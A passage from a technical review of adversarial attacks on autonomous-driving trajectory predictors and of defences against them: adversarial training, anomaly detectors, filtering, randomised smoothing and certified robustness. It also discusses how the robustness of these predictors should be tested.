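The training target can also be wrong, because a car with an altered past may no longer be able to drive its recorded future. In the earlier example of a car that gains 1.5 m/s before the forecast, a perfect forecast has an ADE of 1.8 m against the recording. Training on that pair penalises the perfect forecast and trains the predictor to forecast a sudden slowdown. The training experiments of 2022 altered only the past, but the attack that Schumann and colleagues introduced in 2025 also alters the future, so it could supply training pairs in which the past and future match.

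### Random changes and smoothing

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their adversarial trajectories kept changing acceleration, which ordinary drivers seldom do, and tried two less demanding remedies. The first was data augmentation, in which they added random perturbations, within the attack's physical limits, to randomly chosen training paths. The second was to smooth every path with a moving-average filter, both in training and in use, so that the predictor always receives the same kind of input.

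They tested both on Apolloscape against an attacker who knew the defence. Because the filter is differentiable, the attacker could include it in the gradient calculation. Augmentation worked best on Trajectron++, where it cut the error under attack by 24%, and smoothing worked best on FQA. Together they cut the error under attack by 26% on average and raised the error without an attack by 11%. Since the attack had more than tripled the ADE on this dataset, an attacked predictor's error was probably still about two and a half times that of an unattacked one.

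Training on random perturbations prepares a predictor poorly for a deliberate attack because they rarely resemble one. If each of the two positions that matter to the straight-line predictor shifts by a random amount within the bound, the error reaches at least seven-eighths of the worst case less than 2% of the time. The chance is even smaller when more positions have to shift in the right directions at once.

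Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, found both remedies less effective with another predictor, LaneGCN. Random augmentation cut the ADE under attack by 11% on Argoverse 1, 22% on Argoverse 2 and 2% on Apolloscape. Smoothing in training cut it by 10%, 4% and 2% respectively.

### Training on drivable and undrivable attacks

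In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues retrained AgentFormer (with a map) twice, once on Zhang and colleagues' attack and once on their own drivable attack. They tested each version against both attacks.

| Training | Miss rate, no attack | Miss rate under AdvDO | ADE under AdvDO (m) | ADE under the older attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.2% | 44.0% | 3.39 | 2.34 |
| On the older attack | 37.8% | 42.2% | 2.81 | 2.72 |
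| On AdvDO | 35.1% | 36.4% | 2.54 | 2.42 |

Training on drivable attacks worked better than training on the older attack. Under AdvDO, it cut the miss rate by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for training on the older attack. It also lowered the off-road rate from 10.4% to 8.9%, while training on the older attack raised it to 13.8%. Cao and colleagues suggest that the older attack's unrealistic paths explain its worse results.

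In the last column, though, both retrained models unexpectedly did worse against the older attack than the model with no adversarial training, and the one trained on that attack did worst. Retraining probably reduced the models' general accuracy by more than it reduced the effect of this fairly mild attack.

*AdvDO* reports a 54% improvement in robustness. That figure matches the share of the attack's added error that drivable training removed, measured from the original model's clean error. The ADE under attack fell by 25%. On clean data, the miss rate rose by 6.9 points and the off-road rate rose from 4.7% to 8.1%. If all misses count equally, the retrained model has fewer misses overall only when an attack is under way in nearly half of all scenes. This count understates the value of the defence because an attacker picks moments when a miss is dangerous, but a vehicle that is rarely attacked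 would have more misses and off-road predictions in everyday driving.

### Attacking a predictor that draws at random

AgentFormer is a generative model that allows for uncertainty by drawing a random latent code from a normal distribution and turning it into a path. The distribution's mean and spread depend on the observed positions. Each draw gives a different path and a different gradient, which weakens attacks that follow the gradient. Training against such attacks teaches the model to resist only weak ones.

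Yulong Cao, the lead author of *AdvDO*, worked on this problem with a slightly different team. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, made the attack deterministic by replacing the random code with the mean of its distribution, $\mu_\theta$:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\ \lVert \hat{Y}_\theta(X+\delta,\ \hat{z}) - Y \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{z} = \mu_\theta(X+\delta)$$

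Here $\hat{Y}_\theta$ is the path the model produces from the altered positions and the code $\hat{z}$. The same input now always gives the same gradient. Two gradient steps per training example were enough, and more made little difference.

Cao and colleagues also had to keep the model from ignoring its input. A perturbation of a metre at most can still cause an arbitrarily large change in *f*, the network's internal summary of the past. If that summary becomes too noisy, the model does best by ignoring it. They demonstrated this with a generative model that was given the top-left quarter of a handwritten digit and had to draw the rest. After training with adversarial noise on that quarter, the model drew the same digit from a given latent code no matter which digit the quarter came from, so it had in effect set *w* to zero.

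Their method, RobustTraj, therefore trains the model to minimise a sum of three terms:

$$L(X+\delta,\,Y) + L(X,\,Y) + \beta\,\lVert f(X+\delta) - f(X) \rVert$$

The first term is the usual loss on attacked data. The second is the same loss on clean data, which stays fixed while the attacks change from step to step. The third, with β = 0.1, keeps the summary of an attacked path close to the summary of the original path.

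The last component is data augmentation designed for driving. A bicycle model generates extra paths by pushing each car forward, backward, left or right while keeping it in its lane and away from other cars. In *AdvDO*, similar extra data lowered AgentFormer's clean ADE from 1.83 m to 1.69 m without adversarial training.

Cao and colleagues added the parts one by one to a small version of AgentFormer with a single layer and no map. These are the results for a perturbation bound of 1 m:

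| Training | Clean ADE (m) | ADE under attack (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| + summary term | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| + clean-data term | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| + augmentation | 2.11 | 3.82 |

The deterministic attack accounts for most of the resistance. The other parts mainly restore the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, and augmentation adds almost no resistance of its own.

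### How much the 46% depends on the attack

For the full AgentFormer and a bound of 0.5 m, RobustTraj cut the ADE under attack by 46%, from 5.09 m to 2.73 m. Without an attack, the ADE rose by about 3%, from 1.86 m to 1.91 m. These errors are for the best of five forecasts. With a bound of 1 m, RobustTraj cut the ADE under attack by 67%, and the share of off-road forecasts under attack fell from 30% to 7%.

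The attack in these tests had no limits on speed, acceleration or steering, only the perturbation bound. Cao and colleagues also tried the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which has physical limits and was not used in training. The table compares the two attacks on AgentFormer, with a perturbation bound of 1 m and the ADE in metres.

| Training | No attack | Attack with distance bound only | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
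|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 8.57 | 3.34 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 | 3.52 |
| Augmentation and smoothing | 2.13 | 6.62 | 3.44 |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 | 2.21 |

RobustTraj is clearly the best defence in both columns, but it helps less when the attack must obey physical limits. The reduction falls from 67% to 34% at 1 m, and from 46% to 18% at 0.5 m. AgentFormer did slightly worse with plain adversarial training, or with augmentation and smoothing combined, than with no defence, although the combination did help the small version of the model. The physical limits in this test were also loose. *AdvDO* later tightened them, and the older attack then had almost no effect. It is therefore uncertain how much RobustTraj helps against attacks that a real car could drive. The obvious next step would be to test it against AdvDO's own attack.

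The comparison also complicates the lesson from *AdvDO*. RobustTraj trains mostly on attacks that no real car could drive, yet its miss rate on clean data rose only from 29% to 31%. Realistic attacks may therefore matter less when training also includes clean data and keeps the model's internal summary stable.

RobustTraj changes only the network's parameters, which the white-box tests already assume the attacker can access, so an attacker who knows about the defence has no separate filter or detector to evade. The attacks in those tests may still not have found the worst input. Doubling the bound from 0.5 m to 1 m raised the attacked error of the ordinary AgentFormer from 5.09 m to 8.57 m, but that of RobustTraj only from 2.73 m to 2.86 m. Cao and colleagues trained a separate model for each bound. Training may have stopped the network from magnifying small shifts, or the gradients may no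 longer lead to the most harmful shifts. Both attacks in the tests appear to follow gradients, so they could miss those shifts. A search without gradients, such as a particle swarm, could find them.

### Fewer crashes with a planner

Cao and colleagues connected AgentFormer to a model-predictive planner that replans as the scene unfolds, and attacked a series of forecasts with perturbations of up to 1 m. When the predictor had ordinary training, the ego vehicle collided with another vehicle in 10 cases. Training the predictor with RobustTraj prevented all 10 collisions. In one of the scenes they illustrate, augmentation and smoothing did not prevent the crash.

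The drop in crashes is encouraging, but the test is small and may favour the defence. If the 10 cases are those in which the vehicle crashed with the ordinary model, almost any change to the predictor would have prevented some of the crashes. A fairer test would also count scenes in which the vehicle crashed only with the retrained model. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths, as in *AdvDO*.

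### Teaching the predictor what the driver intends

Jiao and colleagues used the driver's intention to guide adversarial training. For image classifiers, the class label helps guide this training because it stays the same however the attacker alters the image. Trajectories have no such label, but recordings often show whether the driver was going straight, turning left or turning right.

Their method, SSAT, passes the predictor's features through an autoencoder with the same kind of code that Bai and colleagues later used to generate attacks. The code has separate parts for the time gap to the car in front and for the manoeuvre. Training is semi-supervised, so only some examples have labels. The time gap is labelled only if there is a car in front, and the manoeuvre only if it is clear. For unlabelled examples, the code only has to follow a realistic statistical distribution.

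During training, a gradient attack alters the path of one car. If the forecast error exceeds a threshold, the model learns from the example in two ways. It has to forecast the recorded future, and it has to recover the true time gap and manoeuvre from the altered path:

$$L_{\text{semi}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} g_i \log z_i + (g_{\text{gap}} - z_{\text{gap}})^2$$

where *g* stands for the true values and *z* for the model's estimates. If the attack has changed the apparent manoeuvre, this loss gets extra weight, so that the model corrects the manoeuvre before it refines the path.

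The table compares SSAT with plain adversarial training on LaneGCN, with attacks bounded at 1 m. The cells give the ADE in metres without and with an attack, averaged over models trained on three different attacks.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Plain adversarial training | SSAT | SSAT with blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 1.43 / 5.17 | 1.67 / 3.79 | 1.75 / 3.51 | 1.64 / 3.73 |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.79 / 4.52 | 1.06 / 3.67 | 1.20 / 2.67 | 1.07 / 3.33 |
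| Apolloscape | 1.78 / 3.93 | 1.87 / 3.68 | 1.87 / 2.90 | 1.86 / 3.17 |

Across the three datasets and three attacks, SSAT reduced the error under attack by 26% to 73%. (Jiao and colleagues give 32% as the lower end, but their ADE on Apolloscape fell by only 26%.) Without an attack, the error rose by 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2, far more than the 3% for RobustTraj.

The last column shows a version that trains on blends of clean and attacked scenes, a technique called MixUp. Its error on clean scenes is almost the same as with plain adversarial training, so comparing the two is the fairest test of whether the labels help. On Argoverse 1, their errors under attack are nearly equal, at 3.73 m and 3.79 m. The gain is larger on the other two datasets. It is largest on Apolloscape for attacks that push the forecast forward, where the error is 1.35 m instead of 3.05 m.

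### Attacks that the training left out

Jiao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system. On Argoverse 1, they trained each model on attacks with one of three goals (maximising ADE, pushing the forecast to the right or pushing it forward), then tested it against all three.

After training on the ADE attack, the predictor's error under the forward attack was 2.66 m with plain adversarial training and 1.45 m with SSAT. This is the best evidence that the labels help against attack goals not used in training.

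The choice of training attack mattered about as much as the labels. Plain adversarial training on the forward attack gave an ADE of 3.33 m under the ADE attack, lower than the 3.76 m from training on the ADE attack itself. Under the rightward attack, its error was 0.60 m, almost the same as the 0.59 m of a model trained on that attack. This brought plain adversarial training close to SSAT, whose errors under the same two attacks were 3.28 m and 0.52 m. Adversarial training therefore seems to carry over from one goal to another better than Zhang and colleagues feared, at least when the method and the bound stay the same.

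The three attacks are similar. All of them use gradients to move recorded positions, up to the same bound, and none specifically aims to push the forecast to the left or to the rear. A model that learned to shift its forecasts slightly left would do well against a rightward push, although the lower errors under the ADE attack, which can push in any direction, suggest that this doesn't fully explain the results. Because the Argoverse positions are recorded at 10 Hz, few of these attacks are likely to be drivable, and the results may not apply to attacks that are. The results also don't cover roadside objects, against which retraining helped Lou and colleagues only a little.

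### Separating causes from coincidences

Several groups have tried to make predictors rely only on what determines a driver's path. In 2023 Ang Duan and colleagues proposed a causal defence against adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* describes the defence as using an idea called total direct effect.

*Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad* (2020) applies this idea to image classification. The classifier runs once on the real image and once on a blank one, while the part of its internal state that carries a known bias is held fixed. Subtracting the second output from the first removes the bias's contribution and leaves the direct effect of the image.

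Subtracting the blank-history forecast would not protect the straight-line predictor. That predictor forecasts no movement from a blank history, so the subtraction would change nothing, and the attack on its last two positions would still work. In a network, the subtraction could remove a learned bias that an attacker exploits. But the difference between two differentiable forecasts is itself differentiable, so an attacker who knew about the defence could compute gradients through both. A convincing test would have to include that attack.

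*CaDeT* (2024) separates causal features from spurious ones during training. It simulates changes in traffic conditions by altering the model's internal features and rewards forecasts that depend only on the causal features. Its robustness tests perturb the context around the car.

*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Alizadeh et al., 2026) uses a network to identify which road users influence each other, and reduces the predictor's attention to those that don't. The paper reports up to 54% more robustness when road users with no causal influence behave oddly. The method should help against an adversarial vehicle that tries to corrupt the forecast for a third car, but it can do little for the forecast of the adversarial vehicle itself, because a car's own past is always relevant to its future.

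### Broader data, and the lack of a guarantee

A predictor may gain some resistance without being trained on attacks. The FJMP results in *STEP* hinted that more varied data helps, although the model's error was high even without an attack. Schumann and colleagues also credit the model's architecture. ADAPT, which held up best under attack, had also coped best when the test data came from a different source than the training data.

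Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee robustness, even if the predictor scores well in tests. Training estimates the worst-case input with a few gradient steps, and a better search may find a worse one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, argue that the heuristic defences tried so far often fail against more sophisticated, targeted attacks. They want predictors to have a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the forecast by more than a known amount.

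## Can attacks be detected or smoothed out while driving?

A vehicle can also defend itself during prediction. Its software can flag suspicious paths, or process every path to weaken an attack before the forecast reaches the planner.

### Looking for unusual acceleration

Zhang and colleagues noticed frequent changes in acceleration in their adversarial trajectories, so in 2022 they tested two detectors based on acceleration on Apolloscape. One raises an alarm if the variance of a car's acceleration over the observed path exceeds a threshold. The other is a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that uses the size and direction of the acceleration. The threshold detector worked better. It caught 88% of attacks, with similar accuracy for all three predictors, but it also flagged 27% of ordinary paths.

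The hand-made attack shows why false alarms are common. Its six observed positions, which end in the 0.2 m swing, give accelerations of 0, 0, −0.8 and 2.4 m/s², with a variance of 1.44. A car that drives steadily and then brakes at 3 m/s² for the last second gives 0, 0, −1.5 and −3 m/s², with a variance of 1.55. A threshold low enough to catch the swing would also flag a driver braking for a red light.

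Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary paths and randomly perturbed ones, so the detector did not need examples of real attacks. They do not describe an attacker who tries to keep the variance low. Such an attack would be easy to write, because the variance is differentiable and can be added to the loss as a penalty. Yin and colleagues' paths have nearly constant speed and gradual changes in curvature, so they might pass the test even without the penalty.

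### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that one path in 10,000 is an attack. Among 10,000 paths, the detector would then raise about 2,700 false alarms and, most of the time, one real one. The chance that a given alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.0001}{0.88 \times 0.0001 + 0.27 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0003$$

or about one in 3,000. Nobody knows the true rate of attacks, but it is probably far lower than one in 10,000, which would make real alarms rarer still. For half of the alarms to be real at this rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than one ordinary path in 11,000.

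An ego vehicle with ten cars in view would have two or three of them flagged at any moment. It can't brake for each one, so an alarm can only trigger a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. The same reasoning applies to the heading check that Lou and colleagues designed for roadside objects.

### Detectors that learn from traffic

Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, trained detectors that also use the map and the surrounding traffic. Their supervised detector learns from labelled attacks to summarise each scene in 32 numbers, so that ordinary scenes are close together and attacks are far from them. An SVM then separates the two groups.

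Their unsupervised detector learns only from ordinary driving. It uses the same kind of autoencoder as SSAT, the group's training defence, and flags a path if its reconstruction differs too much from the original.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary path. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover attacks that maximise ADE and attacks that push the forecast sideways.

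| Detector | Trained on attacks? | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on acceleration | yes | 0.63–0.75 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Supervised detector | yes | 0.93–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| One-class SVM on the path | no | 0.58–0.64 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Unsupervised detector | no | 0.81–0.83 | 0.77–0.79 |

Acceleration alone was a poor indicator of attacks here, possibly because small position errors can make even ordinary paths look erratic. At Argoverse's 10 Hz sampling rate, a 5 cm error in one recorded position changes the estimated acceleration by 10 m/s². The comparison omits the variance threshold, which had outperformed the SVM in 2022.

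The supervised detector performed fairly well on attacks with a goal absent from its training data. On attacks that maximise ADE, its AUC was 0.93 after training on the same kind of attack and 0.89 after training only on sideways attacks. The attacks in these tests were designed to mislead the predictor but not to evade the detector.

Even the better detector would raise mostly false alarms on the road. When it caught 80% of the ADE attacks on Argoverse 1, its F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real) was 0.81, so about 82% of its alarms were real. But attacks probably made up about a quarter of the test set, judging by the scores of the detectors that did little better than guessing. In that case, the detector flagged about 6% of the normal paths. At that rate, if one path in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 750 would be real.

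Jiao and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.99 for sideways attacks on Argoverse 2. A detector that catches 80% of attacks can't have an F1 score above 0.89, so one of the published scores must be wrong.

Fan, Wang and Li proposed another unsupervised detector in 2024. Schumann and colleagues mention it as a way to keep an automated vehicle from being misled. They also say that their own attacks on control inputs are hard for simple filters to detect, but they report no test of this.

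### Filtering the observed path

The filter that Zhang and colleagues tested replaces each position with the average of that position and its two neighbours:

$$s'_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1})$$

Suppose the filter leaves the newest position unchanged because no later position follows it. In the hand-made attack, the filter then moves the second-newest position from *d* right of the centre back to the centre. This shrinks the false sideways step from 2*d* to *d* and reduces the straight-line predictor's average error from 8*d* to 4.5*d*. An attacker who knows about the filter can raise the error to 5.7*d* by also moving the third-newest position to the right.

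The filter does not affect the forecast for a car moving at constant speed in a straight line. For a car that brakes at 2 m/s², it makes the last step look 17 cm longer, which adds 0.6 m to the average forecast distance over three seconds. The straight-line predictor already overestimates how far a braking car will travel, so the filter increases the error.

Zhang and colleagues again assumed an attacker who knew about the filter. When they filtered every path without retraining the predictors, the error under attack fell by 13%, but the error without an attack rose by 28% because the predictors had learned from unfiltered paths. When they filtered only the paths that the variance threshold flagged, the error under attack fell by 12% and the error without an attack rose by only 6%.

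These percentages are averages over six error measures. If they also hold for ADE, the flagged filter reduces the error by about 0.8 m on an attacked path and increases it by about 0.1 m on an ordinary one. It would lower the overall average error only if more than one path in eight were attacked. With the filter, forecasts for attacked paths would still be off by almost 6 m on average, about three times the error without an attack.

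Filtering also does little against an attack that is already smooth. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining with filtered and randomly perturbed paths did not help when the adversarial vehicle hid a real lane change, because the altered path was smooth for most of its length. The same defence worked against the faked braking, which relied on a fluctuating speed.

### Averaging forecasts over noisy copies

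Randomised smoothing takes the opposite approach and adds noise to the path. The software makes *N* copies of the observed path, adds different random noise to each, runs the predictor on all of them and averages the forecasts:

$$g_N(X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here *f* is the original predictor and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If an attack depends on a precise combination of positions, the noise should disrupt it in most of the copies.

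Averaging forecasts over noisy copies of the input does not protect a linear predictor. The forecast for each copy is the original forecast plus a term proportional to the noise, which averages to zero. Any benefit must therefore come from the predictor's nonlinearity. The straight-line predictor is linear, so a 0.2 m swing still produces an average error of 1.6 m. With only 20 copies and noise of 0.25 m, the noise doesn't cancel completely and typically adds a random error of about 0.3 m.

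Suppose a predictor forecasts a full lane change of 3.7 m if the last sideways step exceeds 0.3 m, and no sideways motion otherwise. The swing produces a step of 0.4 m, so the forecast jumps from zero to 3.7 m. With noise of 0.25 m added to each position, 61% of the noisy copies exceed the threshold, so the average forecast is 2.3 m.

Without an attack, 20% of the copies still exceed the threshold, and the average forecast is 0.7 m instead of zero. Smoothing reduces the effect of the attack from 3.7 m to 1.5 m but adds a constant error of 0.7 m. Under attack, the averaged forecast also puts the car across the line between two lanes, where neither manoeuvre would end.

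### Results for Trajectron++ and ADAPT

Schumann and colleagues tested the method in 2026 on the simulated left turns and the rounD roundabouts, with 20 noisy copies per forecast, adding the noise either to the positions or to the control inputs. Noise on positions makes the copies undrivable because, at 10 Hz, independent noise of 0.25 m on each position changes the measured acceleration by about 60 m/s². Noise of only about 1 m/s² on the control inputs produces a similar spread in position over 12 steps, so the copies look more like the paths in the training data.

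The table gives the ADE in metres, with noise of 0.25 m or its equivalent for control inputs.

| Predictor and dataset | Noise | No attack | 0.25 m bound | 1 m bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | none | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| | positions | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| ADAPT, left turns | none | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| | control inputs | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | none | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
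| | positions | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| | control inputs, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | none | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| | control inputs | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |

The best result was for Trajectron++ on roundabouts, where the error under the 0.25 m attack fell from 4.99 m to 0.49 m when the predictor was also trained on noisy paths. Without that training, the lowest error was 1.41 m. In both cases, the error without an attack roughly tripled.

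The gains elsewhere were smaller, except that ADAPT's error halved under the 1 m attack on left turns. Trajectron++ improved by only 2% to 4% on left turns, and ADAPT by 17% to 24% on roundabouts.

Smoothing with the wrong kind or amount of noise can make a predictor much less accurate. With control-input noise equivalent to 1 m and no retraining, the error of Trajectron++ on roundabouts under the 0.25 m attack rose to 10.6 m, twice its error without smoothing. Trajectron++ usually did better with noise on positions unless it had been trained with noise, while ADAPT did better with noise on control inputs. A developer would have to find the right kind and amount of noise for each model.

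Rebuilding the path from control inputs probably doesn't by itself explain why even the smallest attack caused a 4.99 m error in Trajectron++'s forecast. In the roundabout results, every copy with noise on its control inputs was a rebuilt path, yet the averaged forecast was only 0.53 m off without an attack or retraining. However, large errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average.

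### An attacker who knows about the smoothing

Schumann and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attacks against the smoothed predictors, but their results suggest that they did not. A 1 m bound permits every path that a 0.25 m bound permits, so the best attack on a smoothed predictor must do at least as much damage with the larger bound. But the smoothed ADAPT's error on left turns was lower with the 1 m bound.

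With position noise bounded at 1 m, the attacks even reduced ADAPT's error on left turns, from 6.58 m to 5.72 m. A search that started from the unaltered path and aimed to increase ADAPT's error would have been unlikely to end with a lower one.

The published gains therefore probably apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing. An attacker who does know about it can average the gradient over many noisy copies and follow the average instead. With 20 copies, each step would take about 20 times as much computation.

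### What a certificate guarantees

Unlike a test, a certificate guarantees that no attack up to a certain size on a given input can move the forecast outside a stated region, even an attack that nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee limits how much the forecast can change but doesn't ensure that it is accurate, so the whole region may be in the wrong lane. Conformal prediction instead provides a region that contains the true future trajectory with a chosen probability, but only if new traffic resembles the data used to set the region's size, a condition that an adversarial trajectory can violate.

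Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, used randomised smoothing to certify forecasts for pedestrians. They did so two years before Schumann and colleagues, who believed that nobody had yet applied the method to trajectory prediction. Bahari and colleagues take the median of the noisy forecasts for each coordinate, because averaging gave much wider regions. If $q_p$ is the value below which a share *p* of the noisy forecasts fall, the median forecast $\tilde{f}$ satisfies

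$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X) \;\le\; \tilde{f}(X + r) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

for every perturbation *r* of total size up to *R*, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *R* equal to σ, for example, no permitted attack can push the median below the 16th percentile of the original noisy forecasts or above the 84th.

For the straight-line predictor, σ cancels out and the certified bound equals the worst case. With *R* = 0.1 m, an attack can move the sixth forecast point up to 0.92 m sideways, and smoothing does not reduce this distance.

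*R* limits the square root of the sum of all squared shifts, so it is stricter than a limit of the same size on each position's shift. Bahari and colleagues set it at 0.1 m. With nine observed positions, an attacker could move one position by up to 10 cm or all nine by up to 3.3 cm each.

### How wide the certified regions are

Bahari and colleagues smoothed three predictors with 100 noisy copies per forecast. The table shows the final error, 4.8 seconds ahead, in metres. The certified error is the distance from the true position to the furthest point of the certified region.

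| Predictor | Original | Smoothed | Certified | Cases with a neighbour inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly, but the certified regions were wide. In about half of the cases, at least one other pedestrian was inside the certified region, whereas the smoothed forecasts collided with a neighbour in only 9% to 11% of cases. A planner that avoided every certified region would often be blocked in a crowd. EqMotion, the most accurate model on clean data, had the largest certified error.

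Allowing attacks on every pedestrian in the scene, instead of one, widened the region for EqMotion from 0.99 m to 1.21 m on either side of the forecast. Filtering the noisy copies before prediction narrowed the region from 1.20 m to 0.78 m at the same accuracy. In the version published in 2025, Bahari and colleagues replaced the filter with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in steps.

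The 2024 study, unlike the 2026 tests on vehicles, includes an attack computed on the smoothed model itself. In its example, the attack moved the original forecast by more than 2 m, but the smoothed forecast stayed inside its region. Processing the 100 copies took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, so the method could run while the vehicle is driving.

The bound is guaranteed only for the exact percentiles, which would take infinitely many random samples to compute. The algorithm in the 2024 version uses the percentiles of 100 samples without allowing for sampling error, so its guarantee is slightly weaker.

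### Probabilistic checks on pedestrian predictors

*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the 2022 attack, checked predictors for robustness without changing them. The method samples thousands of slightly altered inputs, measures the forecast error for each, and fits a linear function that stays within a margin λ of every measured error. Because the function is linear, its maximum over a range of inputs is easy to calculate. If that maximum plus λ is below a safety limit, the verdict is "robust". If the method finds an input that breaks the limit, the verdict is "not robust". Otherwise, it is "unknown".

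The number of samples *K* must satisfy

$$K \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 2T_p(N+1) + 1\right)$$

for $T_p$ past positions and *N* neighbours. The fit then holds for all but a share ε of random perturbations, with confidence 1 − η. With both set at 1% and eight past positions, a lone pedestrian takes about 4,300 samples, and one with five neighbours takes about 20,300. For MID, a slow diffusion-based predictor, 10,000 samples took about 20 hours.

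The remaining 1% matters because an attacker does not choose perturbations at random, and the most harmful ones may be a tiny fraction of the total. In practice, a gradient attack on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer found no failures in the cases that had passed, but each coordinate could move by only 3 cm. Even with changes that small, AgentFormer exceeded the limit of 1 m average error in most of the 15 cases.

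Three years later, some of the same researchers turned to randomised smoothing. In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues estimate the probability *p* that a noisy copy leads to a forecast within a distance *s* of the true future. The certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where they replace *p* with a cautious estimate from up to 10,000 noisy copies, so this certificate does allow for sampling error. If *p* is 0.9 and σ is 0.4 m, the radius is 0.51 m. If only half of the copies succeed, it is zero.

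One certificate covers the best of 20 forecasts, and another covers nearly all the forecasts a model might produce. The second is more useful for planning, because the best forecast isn't known in advance, but it is harder to obtain. In one example, Trajectron++ and MID reached a certified radius of 0.73 m at a noise level of *s* = 2 m, the largest radius that 1,000 samples can certify at that level. AgentFormer and MemoNet, another pedestrian predictor, got no certificate until *s* was 3 m.

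Limits of this size are loose for pedestrians. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 6.7 m in 4.8 seconds, and a forecast that they will stand still has an average error of 3.6 m. With *s* = 4 m, that forecast would count as safe even if the person walked into the road.

The formula also needs the true future, which a vehicle doesn't have while driving, so the method can test a predictor on recorded data but can't certify a live forecast. The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies still lead to a safe forecast after an attack. It doesn't directly cover the final forecast, which the method picks by grouping the noisy forecasts and choosing a typical one.

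### Extending certificates to cars

All three studies certify or verify forecasts for pedestrians, and known attacks on car forecasts involve larger shifts. Moving six positions by 0.2 m each gives a total shift of 0.49 m (the square root of the summed squares), about five times the radius that Bahari and colleagues used. For the straight-line predictor, a certificate with a 0.49 m radius would guarantee only that the sixth forecast point moves no more than 4.5 m to either side, which is more than a lane width. The true worst case with 0.2 m per position is 2.6 m. The certificate is looser because a limit on the total also permits shifts larger than 0.2 m in the two positions the predictor uses.

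Schumann and colleagues leave open whether the guarantees for randomised smoothing would give regions narrow enough to be useful for vehicles. They suggest, but have not tested, passing the spread of the noisy forecasts to the planner as a measure of uncertainty, which would not require a certificate.

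## How should a forecasting model's robustness be tested?

At least three studies have attacked Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes. The table gives their results, with the ADE in metres.

| Study | Scenes | Limits on the attacker | Clean ADE | ADE under attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | 100, drawn at random | 1 m, plus limits taken from the dataset | 2.69 | 6.81 | 153% |
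| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | all 150 validation scenes | about 1 m, plus the limits of a real vehicle | 1.88 | 3.20 | 70% |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 100, drawn at random | none during the search | 1.99 | 4.05 | 104% |

By these figures, Zhang and colleagues' attack is the strongest and Cao and colleagues' AdvDO is the weakest. But when Cao and colleagues ran both attacks on the same predictor and scenes, AdvDO was stronger. They gave Zhang and colleagues' attack fewer gradient steps, but even allowing for that, a ranking compiled from separate papers can be wrong.

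### Why published results cannot be ranked

The three clean errors differ. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both drew 100 scenes at random and kept only the most probable path, yet their clean errors are 0.7 m apart. If the error typically varies by 2 m from one scene to the next, the averages from two random draws of 100 scenes should usually fall within 0.6 m of each other, so chance may explain much of the gap.

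Even measures with the same name can differ between papers. Li and colleagues report a clean miss rate of 2% for this predictor and Cao and colleagues report 35.1%, although the average final error was larger in Li and colleagues' test (5.37 m compared with 4.10 m). If a miss meant an error of at least 2 m, as is usual on nuScenes, 98 of Li and colleagues' 100 forecasts ended within 2 m of the true position. The other two would then have to be off by at least 170 m on average to produce a mean of 5.37 m, which is hardly possible in six seconds of city driving. Li and colleagues must have used a much larger threshold or counted only the best of several predicted paths.

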